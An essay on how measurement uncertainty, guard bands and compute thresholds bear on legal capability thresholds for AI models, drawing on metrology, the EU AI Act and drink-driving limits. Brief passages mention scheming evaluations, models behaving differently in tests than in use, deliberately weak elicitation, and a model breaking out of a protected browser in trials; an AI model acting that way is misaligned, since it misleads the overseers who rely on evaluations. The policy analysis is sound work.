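Accredited laboratories already test some kinds of AI. iBeta, an American company, has held accreditation for testing whether photographs, masks and similar tricks can fool a face-recognition system. Such tests measure the share of attacks that succeed, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test and report it. This is a much narrower question than whether a general-purpose model could help an attacker. There is no well-known accreditation for testing dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models, but one could exist with little notice because each country keeps its own register.

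Accreditation also doesn't necessarily cover capability testing. SC 42 has published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Meeting it would qualify a body to inspect a developer's procedures, but not to run a hacking test. Standards for assessing AI systems themselves are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed two general frameworks, ISO/IEC 42007 and prEN 18285, as still in development. A more specific proposal, ISO/IEC 26582, would cover how to assess whether an AI system gives correct results. According to ETUC, members had until 29 April to vote on whether to start work on it.

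## Deciding whether a model is over a legal threshold

Suppose a law imposes extra duties on any model that can solve more than 50% of a defined set of hacking tasks. An accredited laboratory reports 55%, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points. The score is over the threshold, but the true value might not be, so someone has to decide whether the duties apply.

Inspectors routinely decide whether a measured quantity is within a limit, and JCGM published a guide to these decisions in 2012. The guide distinguishes a limit on the true value, such as 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water, from an acceptance limit, which is the highest measured value an inspector will accept. The gap between the two is the guard band. A decision rule, written beforehand, should state how measurement uncertainty affects the outcome.

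If the laboratory's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and nobody knows anything else about the model, the chance that it is over the threshold depends on how many standard uncertainties separate its score from 50%. Here the score is (55 − 50)/5 = 1 standard uncertainty above the threshold, so the chance is about 84%. That might be enough in a civil case, where English and American courts ask what is more likely than not, but it would not be enough for a criminal conviction.

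### Two kinds of wrong decision

An inspector can pass a bad product or fail a good one. JCGM calls the chance of the first mistake the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk, after whoever usually bears the consequences. With a capability threshold, the public bears the consequences if a regulator clears a model that is really over it, and the developer does if the regulator restricts a model that is really under it.

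The simplest rule compares the score with the threshold and ignores the uncertainty. JCGM calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because each side bears some of the risk of a wrong decision. Very close to the threshold, the decision will be wrong up to half the time. People who use this rule therefore usually also limit how large the uncertainty can be, as R 126 does for the test gas.

A guard band reduces the risk of one kind of wrong decision by increasing the risk of the other. For 95% confidence, JCGM's table gives a guard band of 1.64 standard uncertainties, or 8.2 points here. A regulator who wants that confidence would need a score above about 58% to declare a model over the threshold, and a score below about 42% to declare it under.

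The table shows how each rule would apply to two models, with true values of 55% and 45%.

| Decision rule | Score above which the duties apply | Chance of missing the 55% model | Chance of catching the 45% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| Guard band that protects the developer | 58% | 74% | 0.4% |
| Guard band that protects the public | 42% | 0.4% | 74% |

Reducing the measurement uncertainty can lower both risks at once, which moving the acceptance limit can't do. With a standard uncertainty of 2 points, the regulator could declare a model over the threshold at a score of about 53%, and the chance of missing the 55% model would fall from 74% to 19%.

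Traffic police already use guard bands. In JCGM's example, a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. Where the limit is 100 km/h, they therefore ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. Being equally sure that a model is over the threshold on the hacking test would require a score of about 65%.

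### When the guard band is too narrow

Like the GUM, JCGM's method assumes that the quantity has essentially one true value and that the laboratory has corrected every significant error it knows of. The share of tasks a model solves under a fixed procedure can have such a value, but "hacking ability" can't.

Under-elicitation is the most likely way for the second condition to fail. Suppose a model scores 41%, so the regulator declares it under the threshold with 95% confidence. If a better scaffold would have added 12 points, the model could solve 53% of the tasks. The guard band doesn't account for this gap because it covers only the errors in the uncertainty budget. If the law doesn't fix the elicitation effort, a regulator who wants to clear models safely needs an additional margin below the threshold.

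A laboratory may also know its uncertainty only roughly. JCGM describes a laboratory that screens farm animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter, and has estimated its uncertainty from ten samples. It multiplies that estimate by 1.83 instead of 1.64 to allow for the small number of samples. The same multiplier in the hacking test would raise the upper limit from 58% to 59%.

Knowledge from before the test can matter even more. If true values for comparable models centre on 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a statistician would combine that with the score of 55% to get a best estimate of 50%. The chance that the model is over the threshold would then be 50% instead of 84%. Using such knowledge is reasonable in research, but a developer could fairly object to having its model judged by other companies' products. A legislature could avoid this argument by excluding such knowledge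 in advance or fixing its weight.

How often a rule gives the wrong result also depends on how many products lie near the limit. In another of JCGM's examples, 10 of every 100 resistors from a factory are out of tolerance. An inspection with narrow guard bands catches nine of the ten but also rejects seven good resistors. AI models might similarly cluster around a threshold when leading developers first approach it, which is also when the decisions would matter most.

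### Who pays for doubt

The model that scored 55% is between 42% and 58%, so the regulator can't declare it over or under the threshold with 95% confidence. Adding questions wouldn't be enough to change that. Even with unlimited questions, the standard uncertainty in the earlier budget would be 3.6 points, and the regulator would need a score of about 56% to declare a model over the threshold.

The regulator could order a second test. ISO 10576, a standard on checking products against limits, includes a two-stage procedure for reducing wrong decisions, according to iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods*. The nandrolone laboratory also treats a high reading only as grounds for suspicion, which a confirmation test must resolve. For the hacking test, a second stage would need new questions, wordings and scaffolds and a fresh check of the grader, because repeating the first test would repeat its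 biases. Even then, two independent tests that averaged 55% would fall just short of 95% confidence, though three would be enough.

The rule also has to specify when a second test takes place and how to combine the results. If only developers whose models failed could ask for another test, and only the latest result counted, some models would pass by luck.

Some models will stay in the zone where the test can't show which side of the threshold they are on, so the law needs a default. If it presumes that a model is under the threshold until someone proves otherwise, the public bears the risk that the model is over it. The French allowance on breath-alcohol readings works this way, with good reason, because a conviction harms the driver. If the law presumes that a model is over the threshold, the developer has to delay the release, pay for safeguards or improve the test. The regulator could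 also apply lighter duties within the zone, such as extra monitoring.

A regulator who knew how bad each kind of mistake was could calculate when to act. Suppose clearing a dangerous model is four times as bad as restricting a harmless one. The regulator should then act once the chance that the model is over the threshold reaches 20%, which corresponds to a score of about 46%. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the regulator should act at a chance of 1%, or a score of about 38%. Nobody can estimate these harms well for an AI model, and JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. The calculation is still useful because it shows that requiring 95% certainty of danger before acting implies that restricting a harmless model is 19 times as bad as clearing a dangerous one, a ratio that few people who worry about AI-assisted attacks would accept.

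The default also affects whether developers want a precise test. If regulators have to prove that a model is over the threshold, a developer benefits from an imprecise test, because increasing the standard uncertainty from 5 points to 10 would raise the upper limit from 58% to 66%. If developers have to prove that their models are under the threshold, they have a reason to pay for more precise testing. A cap on the uncertainty would help under either default.

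### What the law counts today

Legislators have so far avoided most of these problems by counting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026.

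The article does say that evaluators should assess capability with appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", but it names no benchmark and gives no score. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria for designation. The list begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute, and includes benchmarks and evaluations further down, again without a score.

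The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. If the best model scores 60% this year and 80% next year, a model that stays at 60% could qualify this year but not next, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the set of models with systemic risk may change over time. The definition suits a law aimed at the leading developers, but a laboratory would have to remeasure the leading models before it could judge any other.

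A provider can contest the presumption, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it must use the model's capabilities to show that the model doesn't present a systemic risk. A test score could therefore decide a legal question, and any doubt would count against the provider. The Act gives no figure comparable to 42%, so how convincing the score must be remains open.

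The American state laws also use training compute as their first test. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act originally also required compute costs of more than $100 million, but its final version follows California's definition of covered models (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Extra duties for "large" developers now depend on revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

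California's law, like the EU's rule on modified models, relies on compute, which is easy to count but only a proxy for capability. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law even if it is better at hacking than one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶.

The proxy also becomes outdated. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for instance because training methods have improved. The safety chapter in the EU's code of practice was written on the assumption that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Its drafters warn, in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the threshold may have suited the few models above it when the Act passed but may soon become unsuitable.

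None of these three laws sets a threshold score on a capability test, and no well-known law elsewhere does. California and New York leave capability thresholds to the companies. Both require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set "catastrophic risk" thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk. So two developers could set different thresholds for the same danger and both comply.

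The AI Act mentions metrology in Article 15(2), under which the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". But Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, not the capabilities of general-purpose models.

### Safety margins in the EU's code of practice

The EU comes closest to a capability threshold in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. For each of four specified risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, a signatory must define measurable "risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

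The signatory then applies a safety margin, which works like a guard band but has no specified numerical value. The margin must account for uncertainties such as under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If the risk isn't acceptable with the margin included, the signatory must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again, so uncertainty counts against the signatory. It must also describe its margins to the EU's AI Office, along with foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

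Because signatories choose both the tier and the margin, the same measurement can lead to different decisions. Suppose two signatories set a tier at 50% on the same test, and both their models score 45%. The signatory with a margin of 3 points can go ahead, while the one with a margin of 8 points has to stop. The AI Office could question the smaller margin but has no published figure to compare it with.

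Many tiers may not refer to a score. METR has written a template that developers can adapt, and its example for hacking describes in words a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. The template also calls for "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty", but it's hard to see how anyone could apply a margin to a description with no number in it.

The code is more specific about test quality. Signatories must ensure that evaluations have internal validity, external validity (results that hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A signatory can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and measures to keep test data out of training.

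Samwald and colleagues define reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This is a weaker requirement than reproducibility in ISO 5725. A result could meet their definition if a second team reran the developer's files and got a consistent score, even if a laboratory that built the test independently would get a different one, as happened with Singapore and Korea. The code of practice gives examples of how to show all three qualities but sets no minimum sample size or maximum acceptable uncertainty.

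One rule in the code depends directly on scores. A developer can skip some of the work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error.

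This rule becomes stricter with every benchmark added. If two models are equally capable and chance alone decides which scores higher, the new one has a 50% chance of passing on one benchmark but only a 3% chance of passing on all five of a set of independent ones. The allowance for error makes the rule less strict and the safety margin makes it stricter, but the code doesn't specify how to combine them. A developer seeking the exemption would do best to use few benchmarks.

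### "Cannot rule out"

Some developers already take precautions when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

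In JCGM's terms, OpenAI used a guard band that protects the public. If the company wanted 95% confidence that a model was under the threshold, "cannot rule out" would cover every score above about 42% on the hacking test. OpenAI didn't state a confidence level, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt triggers the rule.

Anthropic had applied a similar rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for dangerous knowledge about weapons.

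OpenAI then carried out what amounted to a second stage, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

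A successful break-in is strong evidence that a model is over a threshold. If experts can confirm that the exploit works and that the flaw was previously unknown, they hardly need an error bar. No single result can show as convincingly that a model is under the threshold, because a failed attack may only mean that the testers used a poor scaffold or stopped too soon. This helps explain why developers say they cannot rule out that a model is over a threshold long before they can confirm that it is. It also makes a law that requires proof of safety much more demanding than one that requires proof of danger.

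Even with OpenAI's evidence, lawyers could argue about whether one browser, one operating system and a set of recent flaws count as the "many" systems the threshold refers to. OpenAI could settle that by its own judgement, but a court would want the threshold to give a number.

Because of this doubt, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The doubt also affected customers. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including work on defending against attacks.

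Voluntary precaution also has a weakness, which is that the company can change the rule when it becomes too expensive. A legislature could make the same rule binding by presuming that a model is over the threshold until its developer shows otherwise to a stated level of confidence. The EU already has such a presumption for models above 10²⁵ operations, but it hasn't stated the level of confidence required.

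## Whether regulation must wait for better measurement

OpenAI and Anthropic already act on capability thresholds of their own, using tests with no stated error rate. Whether a legislature should do the same is disputed. The argument for waiting has three premises:

1. A fixed capability threshold is fair only if its test has a known, tolerable error rate.
2. Present capability tests don't have one.
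3. No adequate substitute for a capability score exists.

Legislatures should therefore wait for better tests before they fix any thresholds.

### Who holds the premises

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) supports the first two. A decision not to release a model could cost its developer a lot of money, so the developer might challenge it in court. Apollo Research doubted that the evaluations available then would withstand such a challenge. In a field "ready for law", evaluators would agree on the techniques and everyone would know what follows from each result.

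One of Apollo Research's reasons was that scores are sensitive to prompts. It cites a study in which reformatting the prompt changed some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though those models are now old. Anthropic put the effect of simple formatting changes at about 5 points.

Later critics agree with the second premise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies and outside evaluators consider the science far from sufficient. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results get less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues likewise find in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026) that many existing practices are ill-suited to agents. The premise is broadly right, though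 an error rate is hardly necessary for confirmed break-ins like Astra's.

The third premise has fewer defenders. The AI researcher Sara Hooker came close to defending it in 2024, when she questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that she overlooks the purpose of these thresholds, but they agree that compute alone shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs.

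Apollo Research asks for research funding and for lawmakers and scientists to work together, but doesn't conclude that regulation should wait. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, interpret Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a case for delay, though he doesn't ask for one in the passage they quote. He said that the science of testing AI "is in its infancy" compared with that for aeroplanes and cars, and asked for money to improve it.

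People who doubt the risks can also use criticism of evaluations. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming (whether models secretly pursue goals of their own) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said this showed that such evaluations use a flawed method designed to grab headlines, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* But the institute's report was about how models tend to behave, so it doesn't show that tests of hacking ability are equally weak.

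### How much error a threshold can tolerate

The first premise is too strong. A regulator can use a fairly crude test if it sets a wide guard band or requires developers to prove that their models are under the threshold. Having no threshold is also a decision rule, and it misses every dangerous model whose developer doesn't take precautions voluntarily.

How much error is tolerable also depends on what the result is used to decide. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. A wrong result that makes a developer file an unnecessary report does little harm, but one that keeps a model off the market is more serious. They would allow some precautionary safeguards on weak evidence, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

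Still, a regulator can't choose a guard band without a rough idea of how large the error might be. Suppose the threshold is 50% and prompt formatting alone could shift a score by 38 points either way. A regulator who wanted to protect the public would have to act on any score above 12%, which would catch nearly every model. If developers had the burden of proof, they would face the same uncertainty, and a strict standard of proof could amount to a ban.

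### Training compute as a substitute

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best available measure for deciding which models to scrutinise. It is easy to calculate from the number of processors and how long they run. An Nvidia A100 processor at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a thousand of them would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The company that rents out the processors can verify the total without seeing the model. The table gives some of Heim and Koessler's ratings, which are first-pass judgements.

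| Feature | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium |
| Ease of outside verification | High | Medium |
| Available before training starts | Yes, as an estimate | No |

The usual objection is that compute becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the threshold. Work done after the main training run weakens the link further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would.

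They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind. This margin would in effect be a guard band, but the lower threshold would also cover more start-ups and university laboratories. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends ways to make the thresholds harder to evade.

Even a perfectly maintained compute threshold would not be enough on its own. Heim and Koessler would use it as an initial filter, after which evaluations and risk assessments inform the choice of safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act works similarly for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its systemic risks, but the number of users doesn't determine what those risks are. A legislature can therefore use compute thresholds to act before capability tests are good enough,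 but it will still need the tests later.

### Process duties and audits

A law can also regulate what developers do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concludes that evaluations alone can't establish whether a model is safe and that regulators should combine them with codes of practice, incident reporting and monitoring after release. These measures don't need a capability score. For example, if developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, a court can check compliance by comparing dates.

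A developer could meet legal duties to publish a safety framework, appoint a responsible manager and file reports on time, yet measure nothing and know little about what its model can do. A legislature could largely prevent this by also requiring developers to register their tests in advance, make a minimum number of attempts, state the uncertainty in their results and keep full transcripts. A court could check whether they had done so without deciding which score is dangerous.

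Independent audits have a similar limitation. According to NPR, the companies that signed a White House document in September 2026 pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but evaluators lack uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the main risks or protect companies more than the public.

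An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own procedures, but would have to use the same imperfect tests as everyone else to find out whether the model is dangerous. The third premise is therefore wrong about duties to report, disclose and keep records, but nearly right about deciding which models need expensive safeguards.

### How drink-driving limits developed

Before there were legal limits on blood alcohol, prosecutors had to show that a driver was drunk. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* describes this earlier offence as hard to enforce. Blood alcohol was easier to prove. Chemists had a good method of measuring it by the 1920s, and an Indiana chemist built an early breath tester, the Drunkometer, in the 1930s.

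Indiana introduced the first US blood alcohol limit for drivers in 1939, at 0.15 grams of alcohol per 100 ml of blood (0.15%), according to *CDC Grand Rounds*, a review from the US public health agency. The law presumed that a driver above the limit was impaired, much as the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities.

Most of the crash statistics came later. In the early 1960s, a team led by Robert Borkenstein, the inventor of the Breathalyzer, compared drivers who had crashed in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with others who passed the same places at similar times. If, for example, 60 of 1,000 crashed drivers were above some alcohol level, compared with 10 of 1,000 passing drivers, then drivers above that level would be about six times as likely to crash as drivers at or below it.

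The Grand Rapids team found that accident risk was high from a blood alcohol level of 0.08% and extreme above 0.15%, and *A Case-Control Study Estimating Accident Risk for Alcohol, Medicines and Illegal Drugs* largely confirmed this. Indiana's limit had therefore caught only drivers in the most dangerous range, as a wide guard band would have done. As the evidence mounted, states began lowering their limits to 0.10% in the 1960s, and later to 0.08%.

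Blood alcohol is still an imperfect proxy for dangerous driving. *The Risks Associated With Alcohol Use and Alcoholism* cites a reanalysis of the Grand Rapids data in which people who rarely drank were at greater risk than regular drinkers with the same blood alcohol. Countries also set different limits. *Impact of a New Law to Reduce the Legal Blood Alcohol Concentration* gives 0.02% for Sweden, 0.03% for Japan and 0.05% for Germany.

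The limits seem to have worked anyway. *Preventing Impaired Driving* reports that after some US states lowered their blood alcohol limit to 0.08%, the share of fatal crashes in which the driver who died was at or above that level fell in those states, while it rose slightly in states that kept 0.10%. The states that lowered the limit may also have increased enforcement, so the new limit may not account for the whole decline.

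This history counts against waiting for complete evidence, because legislators began with a lenient limit and tightened it. But they had a good measurement from the start and only had to learn how it related to crashes.

### Does AI have its own blood alcohol?

Training compute comes closest to blood alcohol in ease of measurement, but its relation to harm is much less certain. A benchmark score is more directly related to harm but harder to measure well. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The Grand Rapids study supplied much of that connecting evidence for blood alcohol, but no comparable study exists for a hacking benchmark.

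A similar study may be possible for ordinary cyberattacks. Suppose investigators could identify the AI model used in 200 serious attacks, and in 30% of them the model scored above 50% on a hacking test. If such models accounted for only 10% of ordinary programming work, the odds that one was used would be about four times as high for an attack as for ordinary programming. Attackers might prefer those models because they are cheap or poorly filtered, so researchers would have to compare models with similar prices and safeguards. Mandatory incident reports could supply some of the data.

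The method would be of little use for very rare disasters. Alcohol-impaired driving killed almost 10,000 people in the United States in 2011, which gave researchers plenty of crashes to study, but nobody wants to wait for even ten AI catastrophes to collect data. The relation between score and harm may also change. A given blood-alcohol level impairs drivers about as much today as it did in 1964, but a model that scores 50% on a hacking test may become less dangerous as companies improve their defences, or more dangerous as attackers build better scaffolds. AI has no measure comparable to blood alcohol yet, and any such measure would need regular checks against new incidents.

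### False authority

Some critics worry instead that better measurement procedures could make a bad test look trustworthy. A polygraph can record pulse, breathing and sweating accurately, but these are poor evidence of lying, and many courts refuse to admit the results. Similarly, an accredited laboratory could issue a certificate, backed by a sealed test file, for a hacking score of 41.3% ± 2.1 points on tasks that have little to do with real attacks. A judge might well trust that figure over an expert who said the test was meaningless.

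Abdu and Jacobs argue that people already treat AI evaluations as if they were standards that experts had agreed on. In other fields, the standards come first and evaluators check products against them. New AI benchmarks keep appearing with little agreement on which to use, so companies can choose the ones that suit them. A company can also cite the tests it designed as proof of its expertise in matters such as child safety or elections, where political and moral judgements matter at least as much as technical ones.

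Gasser et al. (2026) add in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the same competitive pressures shape the models and the tests. As developers learn what evaluators look for, a model may come to behave differently in tests than in use.

The objection is sound, and metrology offers only a partial defence, because many readers of a certificate will notice only the number. An authority could require each certificate to state in plain words what the score has not been shown to predict. It should also look for evidence of construct validity before it spends money on seals, accreditation and reference models. If there is no such evidence, the law would do better to rely on expert judgement, because that does not appear more certain than it is.

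But the worry about false authority doesn't automatically favour waiting. Abdu and Jacobs point out that comparisons with more mature fields can also serve to delay regulation, since AI testing will look unready next to aviation for a long time. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim agrees that AI tests have serious faults but thinks abandoning evaluation would be worse.

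### Whether legal demand improves measurement

Legal demand may help improve the tests, but the argument for waiting assumes that they will improve before regulation creates that demand. Apollo Research compares evaluation with aviation, where, by its account, statistical analysis began to back safety standards only after about 1960. Yet its own timeline includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced pilot licences and aircraft inspections more than thirty years before Apollo Research would call the field mature. Borkenstein invented the Breathalyzer in 1954, 15 years after Indiana set its blood-alcohol limit, and police forces that had to enforce such limits were obvious customers.

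These examples show that the law came before the improvement, but not that it caused it. Governments can also pay for measurement science directly, as Britain does with the National Physical Laboratory's new centre. Creating demand for better measurement may not require new legislation. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing public law on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policy already gives authorities the power to require rigorous, continuing evaluation of AI systems.

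Requiring a test by law can also make measurement worse. Once a law names a test, developers have a reason to train their models for it, and replacing the test may take years. The EU reduced a similar risk with its on-road emissions tests by starting with a monitoring phase in 2016, in which manufacturers reported results before any limit applied. A legislature could do the same for a hacking test by requiring large developers to report their scores and uncertainties for two years, with no consequences for a high score. It would learn how much laboratories' results differ and whether scores are related to incidents. Developers who expected a threshold to follow would have a reason to put little effort into eliciting their models' full abilities, so the authority would have to run some of the tests itself.

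## Forecasts of when evaluation could support fixed thresholds

A two-year trial of a hacking test would be only one stage toward a fixed legal threshold. Someone would first have to write the procedure, build the tasks and show that several laboratories get the same result. Hardly anyone has published a forecast of when this work could be finished, so any estimate has to rely mostly on how long standards take to write and how long tests stay useful.

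### Published forecasts

No survey or forecasting platform appears to have asked when capability tests could support a fixed legal threshold. The closest estimates are in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of leading developers and estimates when each would be feasible. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

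| Level | What the auditors do | When it would be feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, mostly through an API | Already feasible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spend months in the company and repeat some of its own tests | Early to mid-2026, with investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Possibly early 2027, if significant investment began soon | Several million dollars a year |
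| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | Several million dollars a year |

These dates are for checking a company's claims and practices. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that a developer ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules, without knowing which score is dangerous. AAL-1 audits can't detect capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. The later dates also look optimistic, since Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as very difficult when they wrote and AAL-4 as infeasible.

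On the forecasting website Metaculus, sandman (2025) asked in *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* whether at least one leading model will be released in 2029 without an outside test for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025 the 49 forecasters put the chance at 60%. One such model would be enough for a "yes", so the figure mainly suggests that they don't expect outside testing to be universal by 2029. It doesn't measure how good they expect the tests to be.

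Research agendas give even less guidance on dates. Song and colleagues describe metrology for AI risk as a recent subject of research and set priorities for it but no timetable.

### Timetables for standards and laws

An old ISO planning sheet allows up to three years for a standard on the default track and up to two on the accelerated one. A committee can finish sooner if its members agree. A project that began in early 2027 would be due by early 2030, or by early 2029 on the accelerated track.

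The EU's experience suggests that three years is a realistic time to allow for developing a standard, even one with no measurements in it. The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the one on quality management in July 2026. The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

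In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST, Lane (2026) expects that AI standards will often lag behind the technology they cover. Lane also quotes an earlier NIST finding that relatively few projects in SC 42, the international AI committee, have dealt with measurement.

NIST's guidance also takes a while to finalize. Its draft on automated benchmarks still had no final version almost eight months after comments closed. Comments on its uplift draft close on 22 February 2027, so at the same pace the final version would appear in late October 2027 at the earliest.

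Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028, which should increase demand for agreed methods. Britain's contract for the Centre for AI Measurement runs until March 2030, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Neither date is a commitment to set a fixed threshold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that laws and official guidance in several jurisdictions require evaluation but leave the benchmarks, metrics and methods open by design. Regulators may prefer it that way, in which case fixed thresholds might not appear even after the tests are good enough to support them.

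Two measurement systems described earlier took 14 and six years to develop. The survey that led to the GUM, the common method for stating uncertainty, was complete by early 1979, and the guide first appeared in 1993. For on-road emissions tests, the European Commission set up a working group in January 2011, and the limits became binding for new car models in September 2017. That group already had a well-defined quantity, reference gases and laboratory limits, so it mostly had to deal with portable equipment, driving conditions and objections from manufacturers. AI evaluators can use the GUM, but they have no equivalent of the reference gases used in emissions testing.

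### How long a test lasts

AI tests become too easy faster than committees can write standards. When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch had by then corrected Tier 4 and reduced it to 43 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain much of a rise that large. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% on 3 September.

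These may be extreme cases. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and classified 29 as highly saturated, meaning the gap between the best and fifth-best models was small compared with the expected noise. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old.

The proportion of benchmarks that counts as saturated depends a good deal on how the noise is calculated. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on 10,000 questions. The usual formula gives the gap a standard uncertainty of about 0.5 points, so the models clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root, here 100, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results. That raises the uncertainty to 4.6 points, which makes the two models hard to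 tell apart. The study sorts benchmarks into five categories, and only 18% would stay in the same category under the usual formula, although their order would hardly change.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but the evidence is weak because their sample had only four private benchmarks. The finding is still plausible, because models can improve even when secrecy keeps them from memorising answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

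Tests also stop being informative at different times. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) follows 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing, which makes it harder to compare models over long periods.

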